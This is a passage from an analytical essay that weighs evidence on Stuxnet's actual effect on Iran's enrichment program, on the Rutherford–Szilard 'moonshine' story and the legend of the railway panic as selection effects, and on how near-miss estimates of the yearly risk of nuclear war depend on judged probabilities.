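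Inspectors counted six cascades enriching uranium in the second module before the losses and six afterwards. Most of the cascades that Iran disconnected must therefore have been among the 12 that were under vacuum but producing nothing, which would explain why production held up. Those cascades may have been idle because of earlier trouble, which Stuxnet could also have caused.

A rough calculation also shows how hard it is to get from 1,000 centrifuges to a delay of years. Suppose that six of the 28 cascades enriching uranium in August 2009 had produced nothing for the whole of the following year:

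lost output = 12 months × 6 ÷ 28 ≈ 2.6 months of production

This is close to Slayton's figure, though it leaves out damage to confidence and time spent searching for the fault. Langner gives those effects more weight. He thinks the attackers wanted to shorten the machines' lives and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence, rather than wreck the plant all at once. This fits what he found in the code. But nobody outside Iran can measure how much time its engineers lost to confusion, so his two-year estimate is much harder to check than a count of machines.

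Writers can also make the effect look larger or smaller by choosing what to count and when. Farwell and Rohozinski point to a 23% fall in operating centrifuges between mid-2009 and mid-2010, which they say "may have been" due to Stuxnet. The Cato Institute says the number of operating centrifuges rose during the attack. The IAEA counted 28 cascades enriching uranium in August 2009 and 23 a year later. By November 2010, Iran had about 1,000 more centrifuges enriching than in August, so a comparison that ends in November makes the effect look much smaller than one that ends in August.

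Iran halted all enrichment for about a week that November, four months after Stuxnet became public knowledge. Albright and colleagues could not tell whether damage had forced the halt or Iran was cleaning the worm out of its computers.

### Barzashka's case that Iran gained

Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, published the most thorough challenge to the claim that the Stuxnet attack succeeded. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argued that the evidence of the worm's impact was "circumstantial and inconclusive". She relied on the IAEA's inspection data, which she considered the most credible information available about Iran's centrifuges.

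The data showed the plant's performance improving from year to year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. The Cato Institute reports that output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms a month during the attack. Barzashka acknowledged that output might have grown even faster without the worm but wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, that "there was no setback during that period".

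She went further and argued that, in retrospect, Stuxnet "was of net benefit to Iran" (quoted in Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities*). In her account, the attack exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed and made it protect its plants more carefully, which made similar attacks harder later. Meanwhile, she argued, the rest of the world thought the program had suffered badly, so Iran could make progress with less attention.

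Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports that intelligence agencies disagreed, saying the worm had undoubtedly slowed production. They may have had better information than she did. But agencies that carried out the attack, or whose allies did, also had a reason to call it a success, and their statement cannot settle the question without published evidence.

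The same inspection reports support a better objection. Albright and colleagues pointed out that Natanz was producing uranium far below the rate its centrifuges were designed for. After February 2010, Iran also had to feed in proportionally more raw material to get the same output, which suggests that the machines were working less efficiently. Stuxnet could have done real damage even as production rose, if production would have risen faster without it. As with Petrov's alarm, the argument depends on an alternative outcome that nobody could observe.

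Barzashka's claim that Iran came out ahead is speculative because it needs the same kind of comparison. It assumes that, without the attack, Iran would have protected its plants less well and faced closer scrutiny. It also depends on the worm's discovery, since Iran could not have learned anything from a worm that nobody noticed. Barzashka is right that the evidence is circumstantial and that no fall in output is visible, but the evidence is strong enough to show that centrifuges broke.

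### Who made it, and at what cost

In early 2011, Farwell and Rohozinski wrote that there was no proof of who had launched the attack. They also thought the code was less advanced than its reputation suggested. In their view, it combined existing criminal hacking techniques, and some of it was possibly linked to Russian programmers. They were describing the version that spread widely. Langner later judged the earlier version far more complex and thought it required detailed knowledge of how Natanz worked.

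Most accounts now attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The *New York Times* reported in January 2011 that the worm was a joint project and that Israel had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. Schneier noted the report at the time in *More Stuxnet News*. David Sanger, one of the article's three reporters, published a much fuller account in 2012, based on interviews with officials, some of whom had taken part. It gave the operation's name as Olympic Games.

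Many later accounts of the planning derive from Sanger's. Aanonsen calls his book one of the few available sources on the operation and relies heavily on it and on Zetter's, so her chapter does not independently confirm who was responsible. The technical evidence supports Sanger's account without proving it. Few governments could have had both a motive and such detailed knowledge of the plant, and the attackers' restraint suggests an intelligence service more than a criminal gang. The United States and Israel were very probably responsible, but details such as what President Bush told his staff have much weaker support.

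The cost is harder to establish, because neither government has published what it spent. Slayton argues that the attack probably cost its makers far more than it cost Iran. Breaking into a computer can be cheap, but sabotaging a machine requires knowing how the whole plant behaves. Engineers carry much of that knowledge in their heads, so the attackers needed spies as well as programmers. She adds that both sides valued the nuclear program far more than they spent on attacking or defending it, so a high price would not have made the operation irrational.

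Lindsay, a political scientist, had reached a similar view in a 2013 article, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*. Many officials then believed that computer attacks would help weak states and terrorists against strong states. He argued that Stuxnet supported the opposite conclusion, because only a powerful state could easily manage such a complicated attack, and even a powerful state gained only a marginal advantage from it. He judged that the worm achieved at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

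Langner disagrees about the difficulty. He calls digital weapons "dirt cheap" and argues that later attackers could do without a state's resources by reusing Stuxnet's general methods against easier targets. Lindsay addressed the narrower fear that others could reuse the code, pointing out that its makers had written the destructive part for Natanz alone. Both may be right, since copying a method is easier than inventing it, and an attacker who does not care about secrecy can skip much of the work. So far events have fitted Lindsay's view better. Aanonsen lists later attacks on infrastructure, including power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but notes that the predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor" has not happened.

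That record may be a poor guide to the next few years. Healey's *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (2026) quotes a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance that AI systems such as Anthropic's Mythos make attackers much more likely to find new software flaws. This would lower one of the costs Slayton describes, but it would do less to lower the one she considers largest, learning how a particular plant works.

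The attack also had harmful side effects. It infected more than 100,000 computers around the world, according to figures cited by the Cato Institute, which also blames Stuxnet for Iranian attacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco. The Aramco attack destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers. Iran's motives are less clear, and Aanonsen notes that some writers explain the bank attacks as a response to economic sanctions.

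### How a slow-down became a turning point

If Stuxnet delayed Iran by only a few months, its fame needs explaining. Aanonsen argues that scholars, officials and companies produce an attack's "strategic relevance" by deciding what the attack means, and that governments then act on that meaning.

In her account, American officials warned after 2010 of digital attacks on the scale of Pearl Harbor or 11 September, even though their own government had probably carried out the most destructive one so far. Defence budgets grew. Academic work on deterring cyberattacks multiplied until about 2016, when Russian interference in the American presidential election drew attention to a different kind of threat. Meanwhile, scholars theorised that a computer attack offers a safe option between diplomacy and war, using Stuxnet as their main example.

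Aanonsen says she does not aim to settle whether Stuxnet worked. Her argument would hold either way, so it does not prove that the worm failed. It does explain why so few writers needed to check the damage. A theory about a "third option" requires only that people believe the option succeeded, and once the theory is established, its popularity looks like further evidence of success. Aanonsen herself uses the figure of 1,000 centrifuges, which shows how easily even a critical writer can repeat the accepted result.

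The largest recent change in the account came from Lindsay, one of its leading sceptics. A chapter of his *Age of deception* (2025) reinterprets Stuxnet as "secret diplomacy". As Healey describes it, the secret operation helped Washington to talk Israel out of attacking Iran and to draw Iran into negotiations. Lindsay now thinks this explains the case better than his earlier treatment of it as cyberwarfare. In a summary of his talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, he places the worm within a two-decade series of secret campaigns. A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment had also suggested that Stuxnet "may have dissuaded" an Israeli air strike and gained time for the 2015 nuclear agreement.

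On this reading, Stuxnet could have succeeded without breaking many centrifuges, as long as Israel's leaders thought it was working. But this claim is harder to test than one about physical damage. Inspectors could count centrifuges, but there is no similar record to show whether Stuxnet prevented a war. The officials who know what Israel intended also have reputations to protect.

The evidence that the worm pushed Iran into negotiating is also thin. The Cato Institute points out that Iran offered to open its program to intrusive inspections in 2003, when it had 164 working centrifuges, and in 2010 accepted a deal to send uranium abroad, months before anyone had identified the worm. The 2015 agreement allowed it 5,060 centrifuges. Even if Stuxnet held off an attack for a time, Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025, and Natanz was among the targets.

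### Breaking machines and stopping a program

The claim that software can destroy machinery is well established, and it does not depend on the exact number of centrifuges, who sent the worm or how Iran's leaders reacted. There is also evidence from outside Natanz. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory damaged a generator by computer in a staged attack.

Stuxnet gives little support to the separate claim that sabotage stops a program, which matters most to anyone who wants to hold back a rival's AI project by the same means. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Most of that growth came after the attack, so it shows that Iran's losses in 2010 were temporary, though not how large they were. Natanz was still running in 2021, when, according to Aanonsen, Israel destroyed centrifuges there in another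 cyberattack.

A country that can replace centrifuges faster than an attacker can break them will keep enriching uranium. Langner calculates that in the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He doubts that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran by more than two years. Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a nuclear bomb.

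## Asking how an example was chosen: Rutherford, Szilard and technology panics

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, did use the word "moonshine" about atomic power in September 1933. Hardly anyone would quote the remark today if the atomic bomb had not followed twelve years later. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by how cases are noticed, remembered or chosen. Because of it, a true story can be very weak evidence.

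Both sides of the argument about AI risk have a favourite story of this kind. People who worry about advanced AI cite Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who supposedly answered Rutherford by conceiving the nuclear chain reaction a day later. Hendrycks and colleagues tell this story, as does the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved within 24 hours. People who dismiss the worry answer that every new technology has caused a baseless panic. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, for example, told a conference that "everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world".

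### What Rutherford said

Rutherford spoke in Leicester at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, on 11 September according to *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), a report in *Nature*. The Times summarised his talk the next morning, and *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011), a physics blog post, reproduces the passage. He discussed experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. According to The Times, he called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine.

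He was right about the proton beam. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to that discovery, each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused one. With protons of one million electronvolts, the return is tiny:

energy out ÷ energy in ≈ 17 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 6 million

It is less clear whether Rutherford was also ruling out every other method. Badash and colleagues quote a version in which he limits the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. A cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), has no such limit, and neither does the text in The Times. A biography published in 1939 has him say that commercial control of atomic energy was "not likely ever" to come. The limited claim was true in 1933 and only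 the broader forecast failed, so anyone who quotes just the word "moonshine" is choosing the broader version without telling the reader.

### How soon Szilard had the idea

Szilard was living in London as a refugee from Nazi Germany. He later recalled reading about the speech in the newspapers and thinking of a chain reaction as he crossed Southampton Row. If an element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going.

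The historian Jardine, in *A Point of View*, points out that Szilard told this story in two ways. In one version he has the idea at once, on 12 September. In the other he frets for weeks in his hotel room and on long walks before having it in early October. Jardine prefers the later date, partly because Szilard said a heavy cold had kept him from attending the lecture, but she calls this surmise. In another reminiscence, Szilard was unsure whether the meeting had taken place in August, September or October. Every version comes from his own memory, so one can't be used to confirm another.

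Many of the story's precise details come from Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which opens on Tuesday 12 September with drizzle in the forecast. Alex Wellerstein quotes the scene on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog and adds that the timing is disputed. Other writers have changed the details. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* has Szilard coming from Rutherford's lecture, but he had missed it. UC San Diego's archive exhibit *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* puts him at the corner of High Holborn but states that nobody knows the exact spot.

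Szilard had no idea which element would work, and this matters more than a delay of three weeks, which would not hurt most arguments. Wellerstein found that most of the patent Szilard filed in 1934 describes a device that would have failed. In its main example, carbon and beryllium exchange particles, one of which seems to be a pair of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor", and that physicists had good reason to ignore it at the time. A reader who knew the patents well objected that Szilard's speculation about neutron pairs had a respectable precedent, because Rutherford himself had proposed them in 1920.

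The discovery Szilard needed came in December 1938, more than five years after the speech, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium hit by neutrons had produced barium, a much lighter element. Other physicists soon explained this as fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after the speech. Szilard had nearly given up. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, asking to withdraw it because the element indium had turned out not to work. Anyone judging the dispute that December would have concluded that Rutherford was right and Szilard was wrong. A month later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

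The story therefore shows one physicist finding the right general idea within weeks and then waiting years for a discovery that others made, rather than a problem going from impossible to solved in a day. This also weakens the remark by Hendrycks and colleagues that AI is "at a similar stage". They add that machines can already learn and may come to exceed human intelligence in some areas, which would make 1939 a closer match than 1933.

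### Did Rutherford mean it?

The historian of science John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford took atomic energy much more seriously than he let on. According to Backreaction, Jenkin thinks Rutherford foresaw a terrible new weapon and adopted "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" it.

Some evidence in Badash and colleagues fits this view. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that nuclear experiments might someday matter to Britain's defence. Hankey took this as a serious hunch, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether it was more than idle talk.

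Other evidence suggests that Rutherford said what he thought. As early as August 1914, he discussed the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* with a New Zealand newspaper. In the Herald's *Radio Activity*, he called them a dream of the future because nobody had found a way to change the rate at which radioactive atoms decay. When Szilard brought him a plan for a chain reaction that used protons, Rutherford complained about it to the first person he met in the corridor. In January 1936, he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could produce them efficiently. He is unlikely to have said this in a public lecture if he was trying to hide the route to a bomb.

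Jenkin's theory is possible, but Rutherford could also have doubted the known methods while keeping an open mind about new ones. If Jenkin is right, the anecdote is about an expert who saw what was coming and reassured the public anyway, rather than one who failed to see it.

### The doctors who feared the railway

The best-known example of a railway panic is a report by a Bavarian medical board from about 1835. The doctors supposedly warned that the speed of trains would give passengers a mental illness called *delirium furiosum*. They also wanted a fence at least six feet high on both sides of the track, because just seeing a locomotive pass could cause the disease.

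Nobody has found this report. *Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994), a partly satirical essay on the case, traces the story to the Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke, who used it some forty years after the first German railway opened to mock the south as backward. Later historians cited him or one another. The historian Franz Feldhaus questioned the report in 1920, and researchers then searched the Bavarian archives repeatedly without success. The transport archive in Nuremberg eventually decided that it had never existed. A celebratory volume on the railway's anniversary mentions only a barber who warned that steam and speed would make people ill.

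Adolf Hitler used the story in *Mein Kampf* to ridicule experts. It still circulates, and Gizmodo presents the report as a real study. Deutinger's *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“*, a 2012 article in the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, calls the report "alleged". Another popular claim is that people expected fast trains to make women's uteruses fly out. IFLScience, in *People once believed that women's uteruses would fly out on speeding trains*, takes this claim from a remark by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell. It could not find a source for the speed of 50 miles an hour that she mentioned, but it says that some physicians did worry about the effect of travel on the womb.

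Some fears about trains were groundless. Victorian doctors, for example, speculated that the jolting could drive passengers mad. But trains also crashed and killed people, and Joerges notes that demands for safer railways led to lasting improvements. Some fears about electricity were justified too. In 1889 New Yorkers watched a lineman die in the overhead wires, and their demand that companies bury the cables was a response to a real danger. No one seems to have found a serious prediction that trains or electric light would end the world, which the comparison with AI requires.

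### Why each side needs the other's cases

Even a genuine railway panic would be only one case with a known outcome. To learn how reliable experts' opinions are, one needs to count how many of their denials proved right and how many proved wrong, and do the same for their warnings. People who worry about AI quote the mistaken denials, while people who dismiss the worry quote the mistaken warnings.

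Here are two invented histories in which those two groups are the same size:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that proved wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Denials that proved right | 95 | 5 |
| Warnings that proved wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Warnings that proved right | 20 | 80 |
| How often the danger was real after a denial | 5% | 50% |
| How often the danger was real after a warning | 20% | 50% |

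In history A, experts' opinions help predict whether a danger is real. Most warnings are false alarms, but the danger is four times as likely to be real after a warning as after a denial. In history B, their opinions are worthless, because the danger is equally likely to be real after a warning or a denial. Both sides could tell the same 85 stories in either history, so we cannot use the stories to work out which one we live in.

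The early debate about the atom has examples of all four groups: mistaken and correct reassurances, and mistaken and correct warnings. Robert Millikan, who ran Caltech, was wrongly convinced that humanity was "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". Rutherford told a worried friend that atomic disintegration was nothing to fear, since it would have happened long ago on such an old planet. His reasoning has held up as an answer to the fear that the whole Earth might explode. His former collaborator Frederick Soddy raised a false alarm in 1903, when he warned that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives which a suitable detonator might set off. About a dozen years later, Soddy warned that people would learn to release the atom's energy and had better learn to live without war first. That warning came true. A writer could make either Rutherford or Soddy look right or wrong by choosing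 which year to quote him from.

Sorting cases into these groups is hard. A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. Programmers spent years fixing the date errors that threatened computers on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the warning had been foolish. Other apparent false alarms may just be early, as Szilard's idea was in December 1938.

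### Attempts to count

Nobody seems to have filled in all four counts for new technologies, though some researchers have tried to do part of this. For the European Environment Agency in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms about health or the environment, and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. In many of the others, the risk was real or still unsettled. This is a good reason to distrust lists of past panics, but it does not give the share of all warnings that come true, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that somebody had already called false.

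Richard Albright looked at hopeful forecasts instead. In 2002 he assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had in 1967 expected by the end of the century. He judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. This suggests that doubting a confident promise is often sensible, but Albright did not count forecasts that something would not happen.

Badash and colleagues come close to giving a fair sample of opinion, but only on atomic energy. They report the views of twelve scientists besides Szilard between Rutherford's speech and the discovery of fission. Eight, including Rutherford, Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr, doubted that the energy could be put to practical use. The other four did not rule it out. Three of the eight were agreeing with Rutherford's technical point in a single news story, so the eight do not count as separate failures. All twelve were discussing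 a technology that did arrive, so their record cannot show how often such a majority is right.

### What the case still supports

The Rutherford story shows that an eminent expert can dismiss a development in his own field, for good technical reasons, and others can still achieve it within a decade, though in this case Rutherford died in 1937, before it happened. A famous scientist's dismissal of AI risk is therefore not conclusive, but the story doesn't make the opposite view likely.

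Bohr is a better example than Rutherford. In January 1936 he said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical release of atomic energy seemed. The wording is not in doubt. When he heard about fission three years later, he exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" His 1936 remark is less famous than Rutherford's because it has no word as memorable as "moonshine".

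It also helps to ask a doubter for a number. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, recounts that Fermi answered "Nuts!" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about chain reactions in 1939, when physicists already knew about fission. Pressed further, Fermi called them a remote possibility, then said he meant 10 percent. A one-in-ten chance of an atomic bomb was a reason to take precautions, even though "Nuts!" sounds as dismissive as Rutherford's "moonshine".

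The reasons for a denial also matter. Rutherford's was that charged particles rarely hit a nucleus, which doesn't apply to neutrons because they have no charge. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau saw this in 1934. When asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that a neutron-induced reaction that released more neutrons would be enough. Unlike someone who says only "never", he told people which discovery should change their minds.

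## Estimating risk from a handful of near misses

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, though several false alarms and crises might have led to one. Analysts have used this history to estimate the yearly risk, and many of their estimates are close to 1%. These estimates depend less on the history than on a judgement of how likely each near miss was to end in war, and that likelihood can't be determined from archives.

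### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

The simplest method ignores near misses. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same, p, in every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of n years without a war is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is close to 3 divided by n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026:

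95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7% a year

This is only an upper limit on the risk. If the risk were one in a million a year, we would almost always see 81 years without a nuclear war. But those 81 years don't rule out a risk of 3% a year, which would make war more likely than not within 23 years.

The starting date is debatable, since only one country had nuclear weapons before 1949. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, counts from 1955, which raises the ceiling to 4.2%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, start in 1975 because they assume the present warning and launch procedures were in place by then. With 37 years of data, they could reject only a yearly risk above 8%.

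The assumption of constant risk is hard to believe. Hellman uses it himself because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come, but he thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to pulling the trigger in Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to pulling it once a year. If most of the risk comes in short bursts, 81 years of data contain only a few real tests.

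The years are not independent either. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for emergencies, so the crisis may have made later years safer. A narrow escape can also make leaders overconfident.

A long peace may not show that war has become rarer. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated the large wars of 1823 to 2003 as if they broke out at a constant rate. Only five large wars actually began in the 64 years after 1939, but most of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. The study covers wars of all kinds, so it does not estimate the risk of nuclear war, but it does mean that six fairly peaceful decades are weak evidence that nuclear weapons, or anything else, made large wars less likely.

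### Adding the near misses

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. If a coin teeters on its edge before landing on tails, the toss tells us more than if it had landed flat. Near misses may therefore contain information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. If n events each had a probability q of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was:

P(at least one war) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

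Suppose that a historian lists ten near misses and a sceptic strikes out three of them as exaggerated:

| Chance that each event ends in war (q) | Chance of at least one war, ten events | Chance of at least one war, seven events |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 65% | 52% |

Removing three cases lowers the result by less than a third, but raising q from 0.1% to 10% multiplies it by 65. Disputes about what would have followed an alarm, such as Podvig and Blair's over Petrov, therefore matter more than disputes about how many alarms to count.

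Informed people disagree this widely about q. In the small group that managed the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

The formula also treats all near misses as equally dangerous. If one event had a 30% chance of ending in war and nine others had a 0.1% chance each, the total risk would be about 31%, and removing the most dangerous event would cut it to 0.9%. A single doubtful story can therefore account for most of the estimated risk if an analyst has given it a high q.

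### Where published estimates get their probabilities

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) used a model to argue that the chance of a nuclear war in the previous 66 years was above 50%. To estimate the risk of deliberate war in a crisis, Lundgren averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's figures, which gave about 21% for 1962. He then lowered this because no war had happened, and arrived at 14% for all Cold War crises combined.

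For mishaps, he started from a list of twenty American incidents by Alan Phillips, an opponent of nuclear weapons, and assumed another twenty on the Soviet side. He then split q into the chance that someone would mistake a mishap for an attack and the chance that an uncorrected mistake would lead to war. He set the second by his own judgement, at 80% for the NORAD alarm of 1979, 40% for Petrov's alarm and 20% for the Norwegian rocket, then reduced these figures slightly to allow for alarms that might never reach the leaders.

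Lundgren had only one example, the Petrov incident, for estimating how often people mistake mishaps for attacks. Petrov correctly reported that the alarm was false, but Lundgren still counted the case as a mistake by the Soviet command structure because it had relied on error-prone technology and procedures. Including the case raised his estimate of the risk of war from mishaps during the Cold War from 14.6% to 34.9%, so more than half of the higher estimate depends on how he classified one incident.

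Barrett and colleagues estimated a narrower risk, that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They built a fault tree and ran it 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. They took the rate of false alarms from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. For the yearly chance of a crisis, they used a range from zero to 6%, with 2% as the most likely value.

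They had no data on how often leaders launch in response to a serious false warning, because none ever has. They therefore treated every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the outset, and updated on the number of occasions, n, when leaders could have launched and did not. This method gives an average of:

average q = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Barrett and colleagues knew of one such occasion, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For a single occasion the formula gives one in three, which is high because there are almost no data, not because Yeltsin's conduct was alarming. If he never considered a launch, the case does not count and the estimate rises to one in two. Removing a doubtful near miss can therefore increase the estimated danger, because the method counts each near miss as an occasion when leaders considered a launch and decided against it.

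Their median estimate was 0.9% a year and their mean was 2%. The 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350, and they advised readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. The model is more useful for comparing safety measures. For example, if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. That comparison could hold even if both figures are too high, provided the model represents the main causes correctly.

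Hellman's first estimate, from 2008, covered only crises over Cuba. He explained it for students in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis. One of them did, so he expected a crisis in about 2% of years. He then gave each crisis a 10% to 50% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use each year.

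The recollections of Kennedy's circle supported estimates of the risk of war anywhere from 1% to 50%. Hellman discounted the optimists because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. This is a good reason to distrust their confidence, but participants and observers can also be unaware of things that make war less likely. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* notes that subjective estimates miss private efforts to calm a crisis and rise each time a leader repeats the same threat. Hellman's later chapter gives his 2008 range as 1% to 50%, which would lower the bottom of the yearly estimate from 0.2% to 0.02%.

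Hellman now prefers a simpler argument, which he gives in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020). He rejects a 10% annual risk of full-scale nuclear war as too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years. He rejects 0.1% as too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for about a thousand years before such a war. That leaves about 1% a year, or roughly 0.3% to 3%.

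The upper limit comes from the record, but the lower limit again depends on q, the risk that a crisis ends in nuclear war. In his chapter, Hellman expects about fifteen crises like the one in 1962 in a thousand years and thinks at least one would probably end that way. For war to be more likely than not, each crisis must carry a risk of at least 4.5%. At Bundy's estimate of 1%, the chance of war in fifteen crises is only 14%, so anyone who accepts that estimate has no reason to accept Hellman's lower limit.

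| Source | Risk covered | How the author sets q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren | war from Cold War crises and mishaps | officials' recollections and his own judgement | 44% over 44 years, or about 1.3% a year |
| Barrett and colleagues | launch after a false alarm | a formula for events that have never happened | median 0.9% a year |
| Hellman, 2008 method | nuclear use in a crisis over Cuba | officials' recollections, without the most optimistic | 0.2% to 1% a year |
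| Hellman, later method | full-scale nuclear war | no separate figure; he picks a value between two limits | about 1% a year |

The agreement around 1% is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share sources. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, then checked their result against his. Lundgren and Hellman both relied on what Kennedy and Bundy said about the Cuban Missile Crisis. The estimates also cover different risks, so they should not all be the same.

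### Fragile or well guarded?

Sagan saw near misses as signs of a fragile system, while Tertrais saw them as evidence that the safeguards worked. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, takes both views. It calls it reassuring that "cool heads tend to prevail", but warns that even a low probability of disaster adds up over many incidents. Hellman's comparison to a coin on its edge suggests fragility, because the coin could fall either way. But a weighted toy that always rights itself would look much the same when tilted furthest, so it is hard to tell from a near miss alone whether a system is fragile.

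The outcomes alone barely distinguish a safer system from a more dangerous one. If q is the chance that a near miss leads to war, the chance of surviving ten near misses is 99% when q is 0.1% and still 35% when q is 10%. Survival therefore favours the safer system by a likelihood ratio of only 2.8. Excluding a q of 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 comparable events without a war, and excluding 1% would take 299.

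Analysts can learn more from the details of each near miss. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the plane down. Concorde's tyres had already failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank, so an analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died.

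But Hellman chose Concorde knowing that it had crashed. A fair test would also include aircraft that had equally worrying faults and never crashed, just as a fair test of Rutherford's scepticism would include denials that proved right.

The useful facts about a nuclear alarm are how many independent safeguards remained when it ended and whether it would have ended the same way with other people on duty. Bennett, in a chapter on case studies, recommends process tracing, or following the steps by which an event unfolded, because it can work with few cases. Participants' fear is a poor substitute for these facts because, as *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* points out, they may feel in great danger when the risk is small or miss a real danger altogether.

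Trends would also help, because if people learn from false alarms, serious ones should become rarer and repaired faults should not return. Outsiders cannot check this for the United States, since NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues. Comparable Russian figures would show whether the American rates are typical, as Barrett and colleagues assume in their model.

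Hellman would like governments to declassify more war games, which could show how often players escalate. But players know that nobody will die, so their choices are only a rough guide to q. Even good data on each part of the system might not be enough to estimate the risk. *Nuclear Deterrence*, a study of the American system as it stood in 1962, argues that the whole system can fail in ways that have no obvious connection to the failure of any component.

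Forecasters can supply a different kind of evidence. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that estimating the probability of specified events could help governments manage escalation. Forecasts of intermediate steps, such as a change in alert levels, are easier to score than forecasts of nuclear war because the steps happen more often. A good record on those steps would be some reason to trust a forecaster's q, though it would not test their forecasts of the final decision to launch.

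### Would anyone be here to count?

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to estimate its probability. Anyone who makes such an estimate therefore belongs to a species that has survived, however dangerous its world is. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers.

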